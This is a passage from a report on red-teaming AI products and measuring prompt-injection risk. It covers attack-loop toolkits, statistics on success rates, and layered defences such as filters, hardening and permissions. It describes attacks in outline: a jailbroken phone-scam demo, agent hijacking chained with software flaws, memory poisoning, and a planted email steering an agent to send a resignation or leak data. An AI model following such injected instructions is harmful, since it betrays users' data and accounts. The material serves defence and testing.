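| Model benchmark | Differences between models on a fixed set of prompts | Harms that nobody has put in the set; flaws in tools and permissions |
| Red-team operation | Chains of weaknesses in one product; new kinds of harm | Whatever lies outside its scope, time and skills |
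| External expert test | Attacks that need rare knowledge; the company's own blind spots | Parts of the product that the company doesn't open to the testers |

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a harm that a benchmark would have missed. To test whether a new model was persuasive enough to run scams, they jailbroke it, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They ended up with a working demonstration of an automated phone scammer. A benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined, and here the testers first had to work out what the harm would look like. Once they had, others could build a benchmark for it. Benchmarks are still better for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions.

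OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how outside experts found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. In July 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new software vulnerabilities in the product. At first they looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

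CAISI's team included people from both penetration testing and model testing. A penetration tester alone might well have found the two vulnerabilities but reported them as unexploitable, while someone who tested only the model might have hijacked the agent without learning what an attacker could then do.

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on safeguards against people using OpenAI's products to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Tests of the whole product were especially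 useful because they revealed configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without setting off moderation.

UK AISI could find some of these failures only because it had access that attackers lack. By the end of testing, a jailbreak that beat the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI is describing its own safeguards here, although it reports that UK AISI agreed they had become substantially stronger.

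### Microsoft's operations, 2021 to 2026

The largest published account of this work inside one company is still Microsoft's, which covers more than 80 operations from 2021 to October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the products into models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and systems such as copilots and plugins. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. It later shifted towards safety testing, which added harms such as hateful or violent content, but it kept looking for stolen data, leaked credentials and ways to run an attacker's code.

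A model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found models less reliable at judging answers about medicine and cybersecurity, so they brought in specialists. They also tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The safe behaviour that Microsoft had trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but the team did not assume that it would carry over to languages with less text to learn from.

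The best-known security finding from Microsoft's testers is that handwritten attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, which need access to a model's internal calculations. The testers cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been built to evade a phishing detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or stretched logos, which requires no mathematics. Microsoft's own evidence is its testers' experience, without a controlled comparison, so the finding is more useful for choosing which attacks to try first on a product than for judging which are strongest in principle.

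Testers scanned the services behind the video-processing product and found that its outdated component was an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an environment with no network access. The isolation was more valuable than the update because it would also limit the damage from the next flaw in FFmpeg. Safety training would not have helped with this problem, or with a leak in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers. Outside researchers used that leak to reconstruct encrypted replies by observing the lengths of the tokens.

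Microsoft's account ends before agents became common in its products. In June 2026, Microsoft published findings from another twelve months of operations against deployed agents. The findings confirmed some of its 2025 predictions and disproved others. Human approval steps often failed, and testers exploited that weakness more consistently than any other. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way in. Testers frequently combined it with memory poisoning, in which a single successful injection plants instructions in an agent's memory. A tester who starts every attempt with a fresh agent would never see this.

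Many of the most damaging attack chains depended on knowing how the agent worked internally, which testers could often learn by asking it. In several operations, an outside input led to stolen data or access to further systems with no human action after the user had started the agent. Session context contamination worked well and was hard to detect, because detection required analysing the session as a whole, which most of the systems could not do.

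Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone won't reveal failures of this kind. The findings support this conclusion, since most of them involve memory, tools or a long sequence of steps. They are weaker evidence of how often real attackers succeed, because Microsoft reports frequencies in words such as "high", without counts, and its testers are specialists with time and permission to keep trying.

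### Does red teaming deserve its reputation?

Critics say that red teams have no agreed method. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement with the host, scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software flaws, and none of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. These findings are better evidence of what people publish than of what they do. Microsoft's testers, for example, scanned services and exploited an ordinary flaw in the video product, and CAISI's did much the same with ChatGPT Agent.

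Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, give better evidence that differences in method change the results. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to long lists of defined harms. For an experiment, they then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker followed each version to make 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in all.

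Changing the kind of harm the attacker sought typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31. More detailed instructions to the attacker did not always help. On one heavily guarded model, naming a severe physical harm precisely cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%. Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without, at 21.7% against 14.4%, but the examples came from particular source exercises, so something else about those exercises may explain the gap. The attackers were programs, and human testers may respond to wording differently. Even so, a reader can learn little from a success rate without knowing what instructions the attackers were given.

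Practitioners concede much of this criticism. Bullwinkel and colleagues list standard methods and reporting among the field's open questions. They offer their threat ontology as a first step but warn that such frameworks can be too restrictive. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated measurement. That is a good answer to part of the criticism, because if a tester gets private mail out of the assistant, the flaw is real whether or not another team would have found it. The lack of a common method becomes a serious problem when a company uses the results as a measurement, for instance to claim that its product is safer than a competitor's.

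Such claims are hard to check from published reports. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that many campaigns are private and produce only short summaries, which don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. It adds that reports rarely compare what people can do with the model to what they could do with an ordinary web search. That comparison is essential for dangerous knowledge, but it matters much less for the email assistant, because stealing mail is harmful regardless of what a search engine can do. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a full set of instructions could help attackers. Feffer and colleagues propose that companies that can't publish the instructions should at least report how long they are, which harms they name, whether they give examples, who the testers were and how much time they had.

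A harsher criticism is that companies test for show. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless the company tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes the ones it chooses to and checks that the fixes have caused no new problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or similar work. They found that testing often happened just before release, too late to influence the design. One interviewee's team monitored a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing outside it. Another interviewee described generating false reports of a weather disaster, which managers at first thought might help promote the product on social media. The managers later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks, and he concluded that they wanted the blue team, which defends the system, to win.

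Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. But the interviews show how it happens, and the pressure to release on time is widespread. The accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft are evidence that red teaming can lead to repairs, although companies have a strong incentive to publish the cases that went well. An outsider who wants to know whether a programme is serious or just for show should ask for findings that delayed a release or changed a design, because the number of attacks the testers ran is a poor measure of this.

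Some critics complain that red teams study models when the harm lies in systems. This was true of much academic work, and it is still true of any company that relies on its supplier's model tests. It applies less to Microsoft's red teaming operations, many of which attacked whole products. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams to question a project at every stage from conception to retirement, beginning with whether the problem needs AI at all. A team that arrives a week before launch can't usefully ask that question. Someone in the company should ask it, but it may be better to give that job to the people who approve projects than to expand red teaming to cover all of risk management.

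Sinha and colleagues would instead make AI red teaming part of conventional security work, which already has rules of engagement, mature tools and disclosure practices. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that old procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from security, admit that its methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Still, the case for combining AI red teaming with security work is strong for deployed products, because attackers take whichever route is easiest, and CAISI's chain needed both kinds of expertise. A team testing whether a chatbot might harm a distressed user, though, needs a psychologist more than another penetration tester.

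### Why a clean report doesn't prove a product secure

A red team can show that a product has flaws, but finding none doesn't show that the product is secure. The team may have looked in the wrong place, lacked access or run out of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point and notes that bugs often escape red teams with limited access or resources. A clean report should therefore be more reassuring the more likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one.

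A simple calculation makes this concrete. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the product has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the team would find it. If the team never reports a flaw that isn't there, the probability that a flaw remains after a clean report is

> P(flaw | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the email assistant has such a flaw, so *p* is 50%. If a skilled team with good access would find it 60% of the time, a clean report lowers the probability to about 29%. If a rushed team with a customer's account would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. If the flaw lies outside the scope, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 50%, no matter how long the testers work. Nobody knows the true value of *d* for a real operation, but a firm can estimate it roughly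 by planting a few known flaws in a test copy and seeing how many the team finds.

Scope is the easiest of these limits to overlook, because the report may omit what the testers never tried. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". A clean result for stolen mail is not evidence about forged invoices, and it applies only to the version the team tested.

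Serious flaws are still found in products from companies with extensive testing programmes. Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw called AgentForger in an OpenAI agent product. It allowed an attacker to run a hidden agent that received instructions and returned results by email. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after the disclosure. Earlier testers were not necessarily careless, since the flaw may have been outside their scope or introduced by a later change.

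## Automated testing and the measurement of risk

One working attack proves that a product has a flaw, but measuring how often the attack works can take hundreds of attempts. Security teams have to repeat these attempts whenever the model or the prompt changes, so they automate much of the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support.

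### The test loop

An automated test begins with a goal, such as getting a marked phrase out of a test mailbox. An attack generator, often a second LLM, writes an attack and sends it to the target, which is the product or model under test. A scorer checks whether the response meets the goal. The generator uses the result to write the next attack, and the loop runs until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

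> goal → attack generator → target → scorer → feedback to the generator

A team can also send a fixed list of known attacks without using the feedback. This takes fewer resources and tests every version of the product the same way.

Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit can do both. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes its six components. Datasets supply prompts and templates, and converters rewrite them, for example by translating them or turning text into an image. Targets deliver the result and collect the response, scorers label the response, and memory stores every exchange. Orchestrators combine the other components into an attack. A target can also be an email or web page that the product will later read, so the toolkit can test for indirect prompt injection.

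In one demonstration, an attacking model run by PyRIT extracted the passwords from the first four levels of Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot protects a password with stronger defences at each level. The attacking model kept a record of the conversation and used it to refine each message, while Gandalf processed each message without reference to earlier ones. A real product that checks each request separately gives attackers a similar advantage.

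Before the release of Phi-3, Microsoft's testers spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models across 15 categories of harm. They imitated a low-skilled and an intermediate attacker, using both single messages and longer conversations. PyRIT ran the low-skilled attacker's conversations, but people conducted the more sophisticated ones by hand. The percentage of harmful outputs fell in every category after several rounds of testing and retraining. Lopez Munoz and colleagues note that these percentages are inflated because the testers wrote their prompts to provoke harmful answers. The figures are useful for comparing versions of the model, but not for estimating how often customers would see harmful output.

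### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind's security team continuously runs a loop of this kind against its Gemini models. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that finding these vulnerabilities by hand is slow, especially when models change quickly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the design and results.

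In the published tests, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to try to make Gemini send out private data from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 synthetic conversations and split them into training, validation and test sets. The generators used the training set to improve their attacks. The reported success rate is the share of 500 test conversations in which the best text worked. Without this split, a text could score well by exploiting quirks of a few conversations, even if it failed on all others.

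The scorer only had to check whether Gemini had made the right function call, with the attacker's address and the correct private data in it. Four generators wrote the attacks:

- One model proposed attacks, and a second suggested improvements based on the target's estimated probability of complying.
- A search added random tokens to an attack and kept those that raised that probability.
- A branching search tried many variants and dropped the weak ones, using only the target's visible output.
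- A model rewrote successful attacks in many new styles, mainly to produce training data.

In every scenario, at least one generator found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful text cost an attacker less than $10 to produce.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences, first against fixed attacks that the generators had developed against the undefended model. They then had three of the generators develop adaptive attacks against each defended model. In 16 of the 24 pairings of defence and generator, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one. In one pairing, the attack's success rate rose from 18% to 82%.

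In the other eight pairings, the adaptive attack did worse. In one of them its success rate was 5%, compared with 68% for the non-adaptive attack, so a tester who ran only adaptive attacks would have badly overrated that defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models remained vulnerable but gave the generators a signal too noisy to learn from. It is safer to run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

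DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from this system. In a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. But when the generators tuned attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, one produced a text that succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in the calendar scenario. The two tests covered different mixes of tools and data, so the attack method may not explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%.

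The training did help. In the email scenario, the same generator's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, and attacks with random tokens almost stopped working. DeepMind had included the email tool in the training data but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain why the calendar result was so much worse. All these figures are for the model without the additional guardrails in Google's products.

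### Defences that had passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers joined colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere to attack 12 defences that other people had published against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, usually after testing with fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

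Human attackers remained the most effective. On a subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans, because it counts a scenario as broken if any of the more than 500 participants broke it. Real attackers have much the same advantage, though, since others can copy one person's successful attack.

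Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers a large computing budget, and gave some attacks feedback from the defence, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much it cost to break. Few criminals may have those advantages, and a product firm may reasonably care about cost, since raising the price of an attack from $10 to $10,000 would deter many fraudsters. But the firm would then have to measure that cost, and a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, and they recommend giving human testers full details of any defence.

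### What a success rate implies

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal in a defined test. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

> P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 2%, a single attempt will probably fail, but 50 attempts give the attacker about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With the email assistant, 50 attempts could mean 50 messages to one employee or one message to each of 50 employees, and the second takes little effort and is hard to notice.

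The same reasoning limits how high *p* can be after a test with no successes. The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives a simple rule:

> no successes in n trials → p could be as high as about 3/n

After 300 trials without a success, *p* could still be 1%, and at that rate 50 attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 trials without a success.

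The rule requires the trials to be independent. If a team writes ten attacks and tests 30 rewordings of each, the rewordings of any one attack may tend to fail together. In the worst case, the team has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%, not 1%.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers choose their own methods and have every reason to look for one that the test left out. For the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, a near-zero success rate for the old attacks gave no useful bound on the success rate of new ones.

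### Prompt-injection figures in system cards

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection and the malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds a result for browser agents.

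| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling software through the screen, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not stated with the figure | 0.2% |
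| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | Not stated with the figure | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | 15 | Not stated with the figure | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same | 15 | Not stated with the figure | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | Not stated with the figure | 0% |

The browser result is excellent, but by the 3/n rule it is still compatible with an attack success rate of about 2.3% on similar scenarios. The setting also matters a great deal: Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in one environment but usually fell to repeated attempts in another. A firm that builds a screen-controlling agent therefore cannot infer from the coding figure that its agent is secure.

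These results also show that attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for an older model, with success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula would give about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

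Differences between scenarios are the most likely explanation. If an attack works half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts about a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. The true average is 10%, because the attack can succeed in only one scenario. A customer whose product resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are then more likely to work than earlier ones. Developers therefore need to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, not just extrapolate from one.

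Even accurate results for a single model may not be comparable, as two tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate was 63% after 100 attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, an adaptive attacker also had 100 attempts per environment, but the success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic divided successes by all the attacks the model encountered, whereas Gray Swan's figure rises as the attacker gets more attempts. The tests also used different settings.

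Results from different developers also differ in the attacker's skill, the goal and the scorer. DeepMind's 94.6% measured how widely one text worked against a model without external safeguards, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a 2.0% from Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan's figures are more useful for ranking models because they all come from the same benchmark. However, Anthropic published the comparison in its own system card, and the ranking could change if attackers adapted to each model.

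### Errors by automated scorers

All of these rates depend on scorers labeling the attempts correctly. For stolen mail, ordinary code can check whether the marked phrase reached the outside account. Judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT originally looked for fixed strings, such as "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Microsoft later added LLM judges, but they flagged answers that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and they missed harmful answers with disclaimers and polite language. In a PyRIT conversation, a false alarm can also hide a real flaw, because the attack stops as soon as the scorer reports success.

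Microsoft's team spent months building a reference set of several hundred prompts and responses, which people graded under the same rules as the automated scorers. PyRIT also gives each scoring setup an identifier that changes with its prompt, rubric, model and other important settings. Otherwise, a team could change its scoring setup and mistake the effect for a change in the product.

Human labels let a team estimate two error rates. Let *s* be the share of successful attacks that the scorer catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the expected reported rate *q* is

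> q = ps + (1 − p)f, and therefore p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the scorer catches 90% of successes, wrongly flags 3% of failures as successes and reports a success rate of 5%. The true rate is then about 2.3%, and more than half of the reported successes are false alarms. Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If a scorer catches only 80% of successes, the upper bound on the success rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to 1.25%.

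Microsoft warns that accuracy, the share of labels that match the human ones, can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 2% of attacks succeed, a scorer that labels every attempt a failure is 98% accurate but detects no successful attacks. A team should therefore estimate *s* and *f* separately on examples from its own product. People should also check a random sample of the attempts that the scorer marked as failures, because any successes it missed will be among them.

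Human graders disagree too. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, at least 0.8 is strong and below 0.6 is weak. The toolkit calculates it for the human graders alone and for the humans and model together. If the humans hardly agree with one another, the grading rules probably need fixing first.

Adaptive testing makes scorer errors more damaging, because a generator that learns from the scorer may learn to fool the scorer instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out.

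### Testing an agent's whole trajectory

A yes-or-no score also gives the attack generator little to learn from. Shi and colleagues had this problem with Gemini, so one of their generators gave partial credit when the output was close to the intended function call. Their published tests covered only attacks that needed one extra function call, but many agents take many steps in sequence.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, instead score an agent's trajectory, the sequence of things it observes and does. Before the test, they write down a series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They then credit the generator for how far along that path each attack takes the agent. Suppose an injected instruction in a bill leads an agent to look up the attacker's bank account but not to make the payment. An ordinary test would record only that the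 attack failed, while a trajectory test would show that it got most of the way. The generator can use that result to improve the attack, and engineers can see that the agent resisted only at the last step.

Zhu and Yang ran their method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work such as banking, travel planning and office messaging. In the tasks based on the messaging service Slack, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. Testers must specify a harmful path in advance. An agent that reaches the goal by another route still counts as compromised, but the method may give the attack generator little credit for partial progress along a route the testers didn't specify.

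They also warn that a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. A firm that switches to a more capable model could see more successful attacks even if the new model is no worse at recognising them. Reporting how often the agent completes its ordinary tasks, alongside the attack success rate, helps to show whether a low rate reflects a weak agent or one that recognises attacks.

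### Regression tests and release thresholds

When engineers fix a flaw, they should add the attack that exposed it to a regression suite, a set of automated tests that the firm reruns whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool description or a permission. Each entry needs to record the goal, the attack, the state of the test mailbox and the agent's memory, and the version of the scorer. A firm that rents its model should also run the suite on a schedule, in case the supplier changes something without notice.

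Each test has to run many times. If an attack worked 2% of the time before a change, 300 runs should produce about six successes, but chance could easily produce from two to eleven. A rise from four successes to eight is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse. The old attacks that DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 worked like a regression suite, and they missed the attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time, so a major model change also needs a fresh adaptive test.

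A release threshold is a measured limit that a new version must meet before it ships. The firm can derive it from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Suppose the firm expects an attacker to get 50 attempts at the email assistant before someone blocks them, and it wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%. If the attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.1% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 2,900 trials with no successful attacks.

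The firm should compare the threshold with the upper confidence bound on the attack success rate, not with the observed rate. Three successes in 300 trials is a rate of 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The threshold should also specify the attacks, the setting, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the scorer. Otherwise a team under pressure to release could meet it by choosing an easier test.

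Controls that ordinary code enforces should have no acceptable failure rate. If the send tool must never contact an outside address without the user's confirmation, even one unconfirmed message in 10,000 runs is a bug that engineers should fix before release. The firm does need to set an acceptable rate for how often the model follows injected instructions, because no known fix reliably reduces that to zero. If the firm can't afford 2,900 trials per release, it may do better to restrict what the assistant can send and test that restriction thoroughly.

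## Defences built into the product

Engineers can make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, and they can limit what the product does when the model follows one anyway. Training the model or adding a classifier gives probabilistic protection. It stops some share of attacks, and that share may be quite different for new kinds of attack. Limits on the product can be deterministic, with ordinary code applying a fixed rule that gives the same result however an attacker words the instruction.

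How well a deterministic rule protects a product depends on what the rule checks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google can block a new attack on Gemini by adding a text pattern, which is faster than retraining a model. Code applies the pattern every time, but an attacker may get around it by rephrasing. A rule that the assistant never loads an image from an outside server still works however the attack is worded, because it checks an action, not the wording.

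Google combines both kinds of defence in Workspace, its office software suite, where Gemini summarises mail and documents. The easiest way to understand the layers is to follow one hostile email through them.

### Filtering the email

Suppose a stranger's email contains hidden text telling Google's Gemini assistant to find the user's bank letters and pass them on. Gmail's ordinary filters check the email first. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), these block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but a single message in plain business language contains little that they would detect. When the user asks for a summary, a second set of classifiers, which Google built from known injection attacks, checks the material Gemini is about to read. Gemini leaves out any items that contain malicious instructions and answers from the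 rest, or gives no answer if every item contains them.

Input filtering stops crude and recycled attacks before the model reads them, but it is much less effective against an email that resembles normal work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

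Filters also cost the user something, because nearly all email is harmless. Suppose 1 email in 10,000 contains an injection. A classifier catches 95% of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a million emails, that gives

> 100 malicious emails → 95 flagged, 5 missed
>
> 999,900 harmless emails → 9,999 flagged
>
> share of alerts that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

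Only about one alert in a hundred is correct. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only to 1.0%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alerts to be correct.

The product's response to an alert therefore matters as much as the classifier. An analyst who has to read 10,094 flagged emails to find 95 attacks will soon stop reading carefully. If the product hides every flagged email from the assistant, its summaries will omit about one genuine message a day for a user who gets 100. But if an alert only removes the assistant's send tool for the rest of that task, a false alarm does little harm, and the firm can tolerate a classifier that raises many of them.

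Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence. However, the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under attack, because the discarded documents held the data it needed.

A defence that stops 95% of attacks lets 5% through, and the attacker can keep trying. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls 95% "very much a failing grade" for web security.

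### Training the model to resist

When an email passes the classifiers, Google surrounds its text with reminders to the model to carry out the user's task and ignore instructions in the email. Google has also trained Gemini on examples of injected instructions paired with the correct response, which Google DeepMind calls model hardening. DeepMind found that this training caused no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. The protection is still far from complete, as the calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 showed.

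OpenAI does something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an LLM attacker that learns by trial and reward. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test it in a simulator and read the target agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found attacks that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps. In one, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

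Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily produce a more resistant model. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained one version of a small model on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another version on 4,282 from a second tool. Attacks that neither version had seen succeeded against the first in up to 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and against the second in at most 11 (27.5%). With only 40 tasks, all chosen because they were easy to break, the exact gap means little, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

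According to the researchers, an attack tool finds a trick that works and then rewords it thousands of times. They built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacker for new techniques and then trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Training an agent to resist attacks need not make it worse at ordinary tasks, since the hardened model completed 64.95% of them, compared with 61.86% for the original.

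### Rules on links and tool calls

Even if the model follows the hidden instruction and reads the bank letters, the attacker still needs a way to get their contents out. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot send out files. Google says EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images doesn't work on Gemini, which never displays images from outside addresses. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. These defences also block some legitimate images and links.

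Gavish adds policies on tool chaining, which govern how an agent may combine its tools. For example, a policy might forbid an agent from reading a stranger's message and sending mail in the same task. ChatGPT uses a mechanism called Safe Url to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

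These rules usually fail through a route that their designers overlooked. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* collects several cases. Salesforce's agent product accepted images from a trusted domain that had expired, so researchers registered the domain. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could carry data out when the user opened them. Anthropic had restricted the addresses that Claude's web tool could open, but one exception let a researcher extract a user's name, home city and employer.

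Allow-lists can even help the attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor where the list automatically approved the commands the attack needed. Still, engineers can close such a gap once someone reports it, as Anthropic did by removing the exception. A classifier's misses are harder to fix, because retraining it on one attack may not help against the next.

### Permissions and agent identity

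An assistant can leak only the data it can read and misuse only the tools it has. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a privileged program uses its authority on behalf of someone with less authority. He recommends assuming that an attacker who controls the text a model processes also controls every tool the model can call. He also endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

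Under this rule, the email assistant could summarise the stranger's message but couldn't search the mailbox or send anything while doing so, because a stranger can't do those things either. The rule also blocks some legitimate uses. When a customer emails to ask about an order, the assistant can no longer look up the order and reply in one step, which may be the job the firm bought it for. The rule gives less protection if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account, because the assistant then inherits the colleague's privileges, which are broader than a stranger's.

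Permissions can be too coarse to stop an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows any outgoing mail, an injected instruction can make the AI send secrets in a plausible email. The permission has to distinguish between recipients, and preferably between kinds of content.

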